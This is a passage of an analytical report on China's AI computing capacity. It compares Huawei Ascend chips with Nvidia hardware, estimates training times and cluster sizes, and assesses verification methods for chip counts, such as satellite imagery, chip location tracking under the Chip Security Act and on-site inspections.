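| Ascend 950PR | 486 | 919 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 547 | 1,034 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

The H100 and 910C figures come mainly from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The figures for the fastest versions of the 950 come from Lockwood's reference page on Ascend chips, and the H20 figures are Nvidia's ratings.

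Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. In training, a chip uses each piece of data for many calculations, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast training runs. When a chip generates text, it must reread the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) for every new token, so it often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating.

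The 910C's 8-bit speed applies only to integers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper about Huawei's main system, lists 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers among the chip's formats, but not FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format. A developer can convert a finished model to integers and run it on a 910C. Training needs the wider range of floating-point numbers, so the 910C normally has to train at its 16-bit speed, which is 38% of an H100's FP8 speed.

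The 950DT supports FP8, so despite its lower H100e rating, it should train an FP8 model more than a third faster than a 910C working in 16-bit. If both chips train in 16-bit, the older 910C is faster.

### The H20 loses at training and sometimes wins at inference

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁴ operations and the developer has 1,000 chips working at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed:

H100: 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or 19 days

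H20: 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 0.296 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 11.3 million seconds, or 130 days

Now suppose a single chip runs a finished model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. It reads 70 GB for every token, so for one user the limits are:

H100: 3,300 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 47 tokens per second

H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 57 tokens per second

The H20's lead grows as each chip serves more users. A chip can read the model's weights once for all users, but it has to store and read each conversation separately. If a conversation takes up 1 GB, the H100 has room for 10 and the H20 for 26. With their memories full, the H100 would produce about 410 tokens per second and the H20 about 1,080.

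This example favors the H20 because the model almost fills the H100's memory. If the operator spreads the same model over eight chips, the H100s have room for 570 conversations and can produce about 23,500 tokens per second. Eight H20s have room for 698 conversations, but their lower computing speed limits them to about 16,900 tokens per second. So ChinaTalk's view that the H20 is arguably better at serving models holds only for some deployments.

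Inference also has two stages. Reading the user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer takes a lot of memory bandwidth. According to Epoch AI, this is why Huawei has two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR handles prompts with cheaper, slower memory, which saves scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT.

### Links and software

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so a training cluster divides it among many. Slow links between the chips waste time. Links inside a server are usually much faster than links between servers, so developers try to keep the chips that exchange the most data in the same server, which typically holds eight.

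Software determines how much of the hardware's speed a developer gets. Huawei introduced its CANN software in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia's CUDA. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported that developers often found it unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei was sending engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their training code. Huawei has since promised to open most of the software to outside programmers, but in 2026 Epoch AI still considered CANN far less mature than CUDA.

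In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, less than the 76% expected from the chips' rated speeds. Blablová and Rahman multiply that 60% by the H100's rated speed to get 593 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 80% of the 910C's rated speed. But they also say that H100s reach only 700 to 750 trillion in practice. If DeepSeek was comparing measured speeds, the 910C achieved 420 to 450 trillion, at most 60% of its rated speed.

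### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by linking more of them tightly together. Its CloudMatrix 384 supernode joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 B200s in one rack.

The Huawei system fills 16 racks. Twelve hold a total of 48 servers with eight accelerators each, and the other four contain only network switches. Each server has seven switch chips, each connected to a separate group of 16 switches in the network racks. The network has enough capacity for every server to send at full speed at once. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and communication takes less than a microsecond longer. A developer can therefore divide a model over hundreds of chips instead of eight. A second, slower network connects supernodes to each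 other.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Bandwidth between chips | 134 TB/s | 65 TB/s |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |

These figures come from Liao's *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, which defends Huawei's approach but concedes that it is unproven for training frontier models. Huawei's system leads in every row except power, where lower is better. Its lead in arithmetic depends on the number format. Heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* points out that the Nvidia system runs faster in narrower formats than it does in 16-bit. At twice its 16-bit speed, it would reach 360 petaflops in FP8, while Huawei's would stay at 300 because the 910C can't use that format.

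Each 910C also has much slower links than a B200, at about 350 GB per second in each direction compared with 900. The system has more total bandwidth only because it has more than five times as many chips.

CloudMatrix 384 uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per 16-bit operation as the Nvidia rack, a ratio also reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put the ratio at 2.5 and argue that the higher electricity use hardly holds China back, since the country is short of advanced chips but not of power.

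The figures for a cluster of 100,000 910Cs support their argument. It would need 260 supernodes, which would draw about 146 MW before cooling and cost $2.1 billion at the $8.2 million each that Lockwood gives. Nvidia racks with the same 16-bit speed would hold about 31,000 B200s and draw 63 MW. Supplying the extra 83 MW all year at Ulanqab's lowest electricity price would cost about 250 million yuan (less than $40 million), which is under 2% of the price of the hardware.

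The optical network may be a bigger worry than the power bill. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, in each supernode. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have 1.8 million of them, any of which could fail. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with a similar network in 2022 but didn't produce it, because the transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's deputy chairman, Xu (2025), said the company had made optical links 100 times more reliable for the next generation, but gave no failure rate for comparison.

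According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), Huawei has now deployed more than 1,000 of these 910C supernodes, up from about 300 a year earlier. If each one is full, they contain about 384,000 chips, a little over 40% of the 907,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March 2026. Many of the others are probably in ordinary servers, which makes them harder to use for one large training run.

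### The supernodes that followed

Huawei's next supernodes have turned out smaller than first announced. In his 2025 speech, Xu described a full Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. The machine Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), which reports that it can still expand to 8,192. Xinhua, however, gives 1,024 as the generation's maximum. Huawei has also reduced the planned Ascend 960 supernode, from 15,488 chips in Xu's speech to 4,096.

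A smaller supernode isn't necessarily worse for a buyer, since a cluster can join many of them over the slower network. But developers who want thousands of chips connected by the fastest links can't yet count on getting them.

Larger supernodes also don't narrow the speed gap between individual chips. Xu said that a full Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power, so each Nvidia processor would be about 8.5 times as fast as each one in the Atlas. The 144 in Nvidia's product name is the number of dies, and each chip has two, so each Nvidia chip would be about 17 times as fast. Epoch AI's figure for 2027 is 17.5.

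The 960 supernode addresses the problem of the optical network. It converts electrical signals to light within a few centimetres of the chip, and Huawei says that 5,500 of the new units replace 40,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kW. Huawei promises that each supernode will be available 99.8% of the time. If supernodes fail independently, all 24 in a cluster of about 98,000 chips would be working at once 95% of the time. Until the 960 goes on sale, the 950 is the newest model that customers can use. Huawei planned to start renting out 950 clusters in China on 30 September 2026 and elsewhere on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

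### A training run on 100,000 910Cs

The time for a training run follows from a short formula:

Time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved)

A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report any run larger than 10²⁶ operations, so a run of that size is a useful example. Each 910C has a peak of 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 100,000 of them a combined peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations for the Chinese model Kimi K3, and the table also shows a run of that size.

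| Share of peak achieved | 10²⁶ operations | 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51 days | 12 days |
| 15% | 103 days | 25 days |

Huawei reported 30% for a carefully tuned run of its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The 15% row assumes that the cluster works at the same speed but loses half its time to failures, restarts and other delays. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume that a large Chinese cluster makes progress 40–75% of the time.

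Failures take up more time as clusters grow, because one broken chip can stop all the others. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips, 陶 reports, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days. That is one interruption for every 49,500 hours of work by a single chip, or once in about 5.7 years per chip. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every half hour:

49,500 hours ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 0.5 hours

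If each stop takes ten minutes of restarting and repeated work, the cluster loses a third of its time. Some of Meta's interruptions will have had causes other than a broken chip, and good software can work around a fault without stopping everything. But Huawei publishes no comparable rate for its own clusters. It says it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but doesn't say how many there were before. Supernodes may make communication faster, but they don't stop chips from breaking, although 陶 presents Meta's interruptions as a limit of ordinary networks that supernodes overcome.

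Developers also test designs and train smaller versions before the final run, which may use a fifth or less of all the computing a project needs. If it uses a fifth, a project that ends in a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the 100,000 chips for 8 to 17 months.

All of this assumes identical chips. Accelerators from different Chinese designers use different software, links and number formats, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several brands. A mixed site can still run many separate jobs, but for training a single language model, the relevant number is the size of the largest group of matching chips. At a machine like Sugon 8000, which has accelerators from several designers, that number could be well below the advertised total.

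### Meituan's 50,000 chips

In June 2026 Meituan said that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters (another word for weights), but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token. It uses about 48 billion on average. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, and the usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter and token:

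6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

This is a tenth of the 10²⁶ example. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the run would have needed 33 times as much computing.

Meituan didn't name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. That rules out the 910C and the 950 series. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that it was probably the Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB, or something similar. If so, 50,000 chips amount to only about 17,000 H100e. They estimate that the run took about 33 days at 30% of peak speed. With their range for lost time, it could have taken 27 to 51 days.

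The claim is therefore technically plausible. The chips had enough computing power, and Meituan describes the kind of engineering such a run would require. It grouped the chips into supernodes of up to 48 machines, which it says raised training speed by about 30%, and it divided the work among them in six ways. It also says the run finished without the team having to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

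No outsider has confirmed any of this, and Meituan hasn't published performance figures such as the cluster's achieved speed and failure rate. Third-party tests put LongCat near smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. So Meituan's account is good evidence that a Chinese company can complete a large run on domestic chips, but it doesn't show that the cluster was efficient or that a cluster twice the size would work.

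### DeepSeek: running models on Ascend, and perhaps some training

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend chips. Huawei announced that its 950 systems would support V4. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training, but Huawei didn't specify which part in its statement.

Training has several stages. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens, and the whole cluster has to stay synchronized. In much of the later training, separate copies of the model generate answers and other programs score them. This work is closer to inference, which suits Huawei's Ascend chips better than pre-training does. Public evidence supports the claim that DeepSeek uses Ascend chips for inference and possibly for later training, but it doesn't establish that the company pre-trained V4 on them.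 Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important runs.

According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. DeepSeek's planned Ulanqab cluster would have ten times as many accelerators. DeepSeek hasn't published the transcript, but Bloomberg reported on 25 July that the company had paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests that the transcript is at least partly genuine.

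Tech Buzz China and Cunningham tested the four-to-one ratio by comparing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's GB300.

| Measure | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth (950DT) | About 2 |
| Rated arithmetic and measured inference | 3 to 5 |
| Training of frontier models | 8 to 10 |

Liang's ratio is reasonable for running models, but for training, 16,000 Ascends would match only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. All the table's figures are model-based estimates, including those for inference, which were adjusted using tests of real systems. The 950DT is also an awkward basis for judging what DeepSeek had in July, because Huawei didn't plan to release it until the fourth quarter. Liang mentioned the 950 series, so the allocation may have been a promise of future chips or may have consisted of 950PRs. A 950PR has a fifth of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, so DeepSeek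 would need about five of them to generate answers as fast as one B300.

Even so, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 chips running V4 Flash, the smaller version of the model, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. They infer from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that its paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion a day. The fleet could plausibly serve all of them, though the demand estimate excludes DeepSeek's free chat service.

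### Can two sites share one run?

If no single Chinese site has 100,000 matching chips, a developer might try to join two sites, much as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have done. Buildings on one campus are easier to join, because 10 km of optical fibre delays a signal by only about 0.05 milliseconds. Ulanqab and Beijing are 350 km apart, so a signal between them takes at least 1.75 milliseconds. That is well over a thousand times the delay that CloudMatrix 384 adds between its servers, and far too long for chips that are each calculating part of the same layer of a model.

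The developer can avoid most of this traffic by keeping a complete copy of the model at each site. The two sites train on different data and combine their updates after each step. For a model of LongCat's size, at two bytes per parameter, each update would be 3.2 TB. If a step takes 20 seconds, the connection has to carry:

3.2 TB × 8 bits ÷ 20 seconds ≈ 1.3 terabits per second in each direction

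At the price Hanso gives for a private line from Gansu, 160,000 yuan a month for one gigabit per second, this would cost about 200 million yuan a month. A large customer would surely pay much less per gigabit, and a telecom operator could use its own fibre. Developers can also let each site take many steps before combining the results. Exchanging updates once every 100 steps would reduce the average traffic to 13 gigabits per second, but the two sites' copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, and the finished model could be worse.

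In December 2025 the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported that an experimental Chinese optical network had joined computing centres across 2,000 km at 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. This supports the idea that distance alone doesn't prevent joint training. But high efficiency is easier to reach with a small model, which has less data to exchange, or with few chips, which take longer to compute each step. Two sites with 50,000 chips each would need a much faster connection to train a trillion-parameter model at the same efficiency.

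## Can any of these counts be verified?

No outsider has independently confirmed the number of chips at any large Chinese site. People can easily dispute a count when they are counting different things, as in the argument over how many chips DeepSeek has.

### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and its 50,000

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek wrote that it had trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours. That implies:

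2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ÷ 24 ≈ 57 days

The training cost $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Headline writers rounded this to $6 million and treated it as the whole cost of the model.

A month later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article from SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. They gave numbers for two models and said DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. If H20s make up the rest, the breakdown is:

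| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20, at least partly on order | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 24,500 |

Some commentators took Patel and colleagues' estimate of DeepSeek's chips to mean 50,000 H100s, which doubles the computing capacity. Patel and colleagues rejected that reading. They also noted that DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and that the chips are spread across several locations and used partly for the fund's trading. High-Flyer had bought another 10,000 A100s in 2021, which would add the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s.

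DeepSeek's figure and the SemiAnalysis estimate can both be true, because a training run shows only the minimum number of chips a company has. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, it could have used 4% of them to train V3 and the rest for experiments, trading and serving users. DeepSeek said its figure left out earlier research and test runs.

The reported hours are also believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, that is 343 trillion operations per second per chip, or 17% of the H800's peak 8-bit speed. Leaving out chip-hours would make the chips appear faster than they were, and 17% isn't suspiciously high. But if DeepSeek had left out a third of the hours, as ChinaTalk's 50% correction assumes, the true speed would be about 12% of the peak,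 which is also possible, so this calculation can't rule out missing hours.

### What later evidence added

In July 2026, leaked minutes of an investor meeting put DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. If the minutes are accurate and "H-series" means H100s, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s in the spring of 2026, under half of what SemiAnalysis had attributed to it more than a year earlier.

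The two figures could still be compatible if most of the older chips belonged to High-Flyer and Liang Wenfeng left them out. Liang also had a reason to stress how little computing power DeepSeek had, since he was asking investors for money and told them computing was the biggest gap with the United States. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, describe the viral comments only as "widely attributed" to him. Even so, the minutes make it less likely that DeepSeek itself ever controlled 50,000 Hoppers.

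In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* drew a different kind of evidence from published model weights. A model's weights start as random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive training. The researchers recovered the traces and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hoppers. The researchers confirmed the match on physical Blackwells for DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

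Unemployment Labs concedes that the test identifies the hardware that created the weights but doesn't prove that the same hardware trained them. The test also can't show how many Blackwells a company used or where they were. A developer that rented Blackwells legally in Malaysia could leave the same traces as one that used smuggled chips in China. But unlike satellite images, the test links a chip type to a developer without relying on anyone's claims.

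### Who gains from which number?

DeepSeek has reasons to give both high and low numbers. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gain from understating their computing power because it makes them look efficient and draws less attention to chips covered by export controls. But high numbers help attract engineers, who want to work where there are plenty of chips, and Patel and colleagues found job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs with no limits on use.

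| Who | Reason to favour a high number | Reason to favour a low number |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI developers | Attracting staff and customers | Looking efficient; hiding restricted chips |
| Local governments | Meeting targets; attracting investment | Few |
| Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers | Winning customers and investors | Protecting suppliers from sanctions |
| Nvidia | Presenting Chinese rivals as strong | Playing down smuggling |
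| Supporters of export controls | Showing that smuggling is a serious problem | Showing that controls hold back Huawei |
| Opponents of export controls | Showing that Huawei can replace Nvidia | Showing that new rules are unnecessary |

Each side of the American debate wants one count to be high and another low. In May 2025, for example, Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that Nvidia's AI chips were being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. By then CNAS was preparing its estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

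A number can be right even if its source benefits from it, but a statement that hurts its source deserves more weight. Huawei gains nothing by admitting that it can't meet demand for its chips, so that admission is better evidence about its supply than its claim to outsell Nvidia in China.

### Which false statements carry a penalty?

Both the United States and China can punish companies that mislead investors, so a number in audited accounts or a listing prospectus is more reliable than one in a press release. SpaceX reported its chip numbers for Colossus 2 in a stock-market filing, and American investors can sue a company and its directors over serious errors in such a document. No Chinese owner has published a comparable count for any single site.

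These disclosures can be used to check outside estimates. Cambricon, for example, reported making 127,673 units of all kinds in 2025 and selling 117,436, so an estimate cited by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham that it shipped 142,000 accelerators that year is almost certainly too high. Auditors check a company's unit sales, which appear outside the financial statements, less closely than its revenue, but a listed company is answerable for both.

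Chip counts in indictments are weaker evidence than they seem. American prosecutors need only show a grand jury probable cause, and they normally face no penalty if they later fail to prove a number. A guilty plea is stronger evidence because the defendant admits the facts in court. The 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case are therefore more certain than the thousands alleged in the Supermicro case, which depend on converting a dollar amount into a number of chips.

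Lying to Congress is also a crime, but Jeffrey Kessler's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips was a forecast, which could be wrong without being a lie. DeepSeek is unlisted and faced no comparable penalty for an error in its technical report. SemiAnalysis could lose subscribers and damage its reputation if its estimates are poor.

### Could a cluster of 100,000 chips go unseen?

The table uses the estimates for known sites to calculate how much power such a cluster would need. It multiplies the IT power per chip by 100,000 and then by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

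| Chip | IT power per chip | IT power for 100,000 | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.8 kW | 80 MW | 96 to 112 MW |
| Ascend 910C | 1.4 to 1.5 kW | 140 to 150 MW | 168 to 210 MW |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.8 kW | 180 MW | 216 to 252 MW |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.1 kW | 210 MW | 252 to 294 MW |

The 910C row agrees with the 146 MW that the same number of chips would draw in CloudMatrix supernodes.

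A 150 MW cluster with a cooling overhead of 1.2 would need 90 cooling units of 2 MW each to remove its heat. Krawec's study for the Federation of American Scientists focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because their large footprint makes them easier to see. Every cluster in the table reaches that range, so its buildings would almost certainly be visible in satellite images.

A 200 MW site is hard to hide from an analyst who knows where to look, but it could easily go unnoticed for a year or more. It is less than 1% of the 24 GW of data centres that Everlyn and colleagues count in China, and someone has to decide to buy a sharp image of that particular place. Companies may also keep a site's location secret, as Z.ai has done.

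Finding the building also leaves most of the important facts unknown. Satellite images confirm that VNET's campus in Ulanqab exists, but Epoch AI had to assume which chips it contains and guess who uses them. The forensic test of model weights links Blackwells to DeepSeek, but not to a particular building.

### Capacity in many small places

A company could also spread 100,000 chips over a hundred sites. At 1.5 kW per chip, each site would need about 1.5 MW of IT power, no more than many ordinary server rooms use. Krawec notes that smaller data centres may be in existing buildings or city centres, without the features that identify a large campus.

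Regional electricity statistics wouldn't reveal the smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling is 660,000 H100 equivalents. If these were all H100s drawing about 1.25 kW each, they would need around 825 MW of IT power. That is 3 or 4% of the capacity of China's data centres, which is less than the error in most estimates of how much of that capacity is in use.

A hundred small sites cannot function as a single 100,000-chip cluster, because they lack the fast links that a large pre-training run needs. Chips spread across small sites therefore complicate estimates of China's total more than they complicate the list of its largest clusters. This may be one reason why the estimated range for smuggled chips is so wide while researchers have identified so few large sites that contain them.

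### Chips that report their location

The US government doesn't track American accelerators after export. In 2025 TechSpot reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no information on where they were. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as so limited that stopping smuggling has been almost impossible. The proposed solution is location verification, in which the chip itself provides evidence of where it is.

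The chip exchanges coded messages with a server whose position is known, and the server measures the delay. The speed of light in optical fibre then sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

Greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects this method to show only which country a chip is in.

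Measuring round-trip times would have been useful in the Megaspeed case. If the 50,000 missing chips were running in Malaysia, this method could have confirmed it within minutes, without the need to hire a law firm to count them. It would work poorly for the H200s in Hong Kong, though, because a chip in a warehouse can't respond, and moving one to Shenzhen, about 30 km away, would change the round-trip time by only 0.3 milliseconds.

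In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill allows facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) says the March 2026 version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce a requirement.

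The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The bill includes the Chip Security Act, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Both chambers still have to vote on the bill (Techkoll, 2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*), but it will very probably pass, since Congress has approved a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If the one-year deadline is still in the text, the Act's requirement could come as late as December 2027.

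Nvidia already has tracking software that estimates a chip's position from network data and system information and displays it on a dashboard. Customers install it themselves, voluntarily, according to Parameter. It can help an honest owner keep track of a fleet of chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

People disagree about whether mandatory tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who is sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the delay method on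 H100s.

Trade associations want proof that the technology works "at a global deployment scale" before it becomes compulsory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that nobody can prove this without deploying the technology. The supporters have a point, but a demonstration on a few H100s doesn't show how often the system would raise false alarms across millions of chips. Some supporters also have a commercial interest. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that companies specialising in tracking sensitive shipments have backed the bill.

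Security is another concern, since any function that lets a chip communicate with an outside server could give attackers a way in. Foster's original plan, as he described it to Reuters in 2025, would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the later draft avoids a mandatory "kill switch" and would require the commerce secretary to ensure that the tracking doesn't create exploitable weaknesses. Beijing has objected to the whole package, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

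Even a perfect system would leave most of the estimates for China unchanged. It would cover new American chips but not Huawei's, so it couldn't confirm the count at Horinger. Chips already smuggled in would stay uncounted unless someone updated them. A B200 in Johor would pass the test even if ByteDance were using it, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. The results would also go to Nvidia or the US government, which might not publish them. The main benefit would be a better estimate of future smuggling, because investigators could follow up when a chip stopped responding instead of guessing what share of smuggling they had detected.

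### Sending inspectors

An inspector inside a data hall can read the labels on the chips, which a satellite cannot do. An inspection would establish the type and number of chips in one place on one day. It could also cover sites that keep their chips off outside networks for security, which is why the Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents audits as an alternative to location signals.

Inspectors wouldn't have to open every rack. Suppose an owner has given them a list of what each rack contains and 5% of the entries are false. If they open 60 racks at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

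1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 1% of the entries are false, inspectors who open 60 racks have a 45% chance of finding at least one false entry, and they would need to open about 300 to reach 95%. They could therefore test a claim like Sugon's 100,000 cards fairly well in a few days.

Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the March version of the bill provides for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Owners who know the date can hide violations beforehand. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by giving little warning. Inspections also need many staff, and BIS is already short of people.

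Access is a larger problem. The United States can make inspections a condition of buying Nvidia chips, as it might for a data centre in Malaysia. But Huawei doesn't need an American licence to put its own chips in its own building, so foreign inspectors could enter Horinger only with Beijing's consent. Inspections under American law would therefore reveal more about Chinese companies' computing abroad than about clusters in China.

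### Declarations under an international agreement

Beijing might give that consent as part of an agreement in which both countries disclosed their chips, but no such agreement is in force. In the simplest version, each government would declare its large data centres, with the number and type of chips in each, and let the other verify the declaration. Krawec suggests satellite imagery as one layer of such a system. Imagery is suited to finding undeclared campuses above 50 to 100 MW, but inspectors would have to check what is inside the declared ones.

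The hardest thing to verify is that a declaration is complete. Inspectors can confirm every chip on a list and still miss a site that isn't on it. One way to test for this is to compare the declared total with supply:

Chips that should exist = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped

Factories are easier to monitor than data centres because there are far fewer of them. If inspectors counted finished accelerators as they left the packaging plants, both sides would know how many new chips to look for.

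They would know much less about the old ones. Bernstein's and IDC's estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 alone differ by 112,000 chips. That is about as many as Horinger is estimated to hold, so China could leave a whole campus off its declaration without contradicting the published estimates. The number of smuggled chips is uncertain by hundreds of thousands more. Sales records from Huawei and Nvidia would reduce the uncertainty, but both companies would be reluctant to share them.

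China also has a practical reason to be reluctant, because sanctions followed its supercomputer announcements. It would probably want a guarantee that the United States wouldn't use its declarations to choose new targets for sanctions. American companies would object to showing Chinese inspectors how they build their data centres.

Chips that China obtained before an agreement would become less of a problem over time. Accelerators typically last three to six years, so most of these older chips would be out of service by the early 2030s. Until then, the two governments would have to accept a margin of error large enough to contain several clusters.
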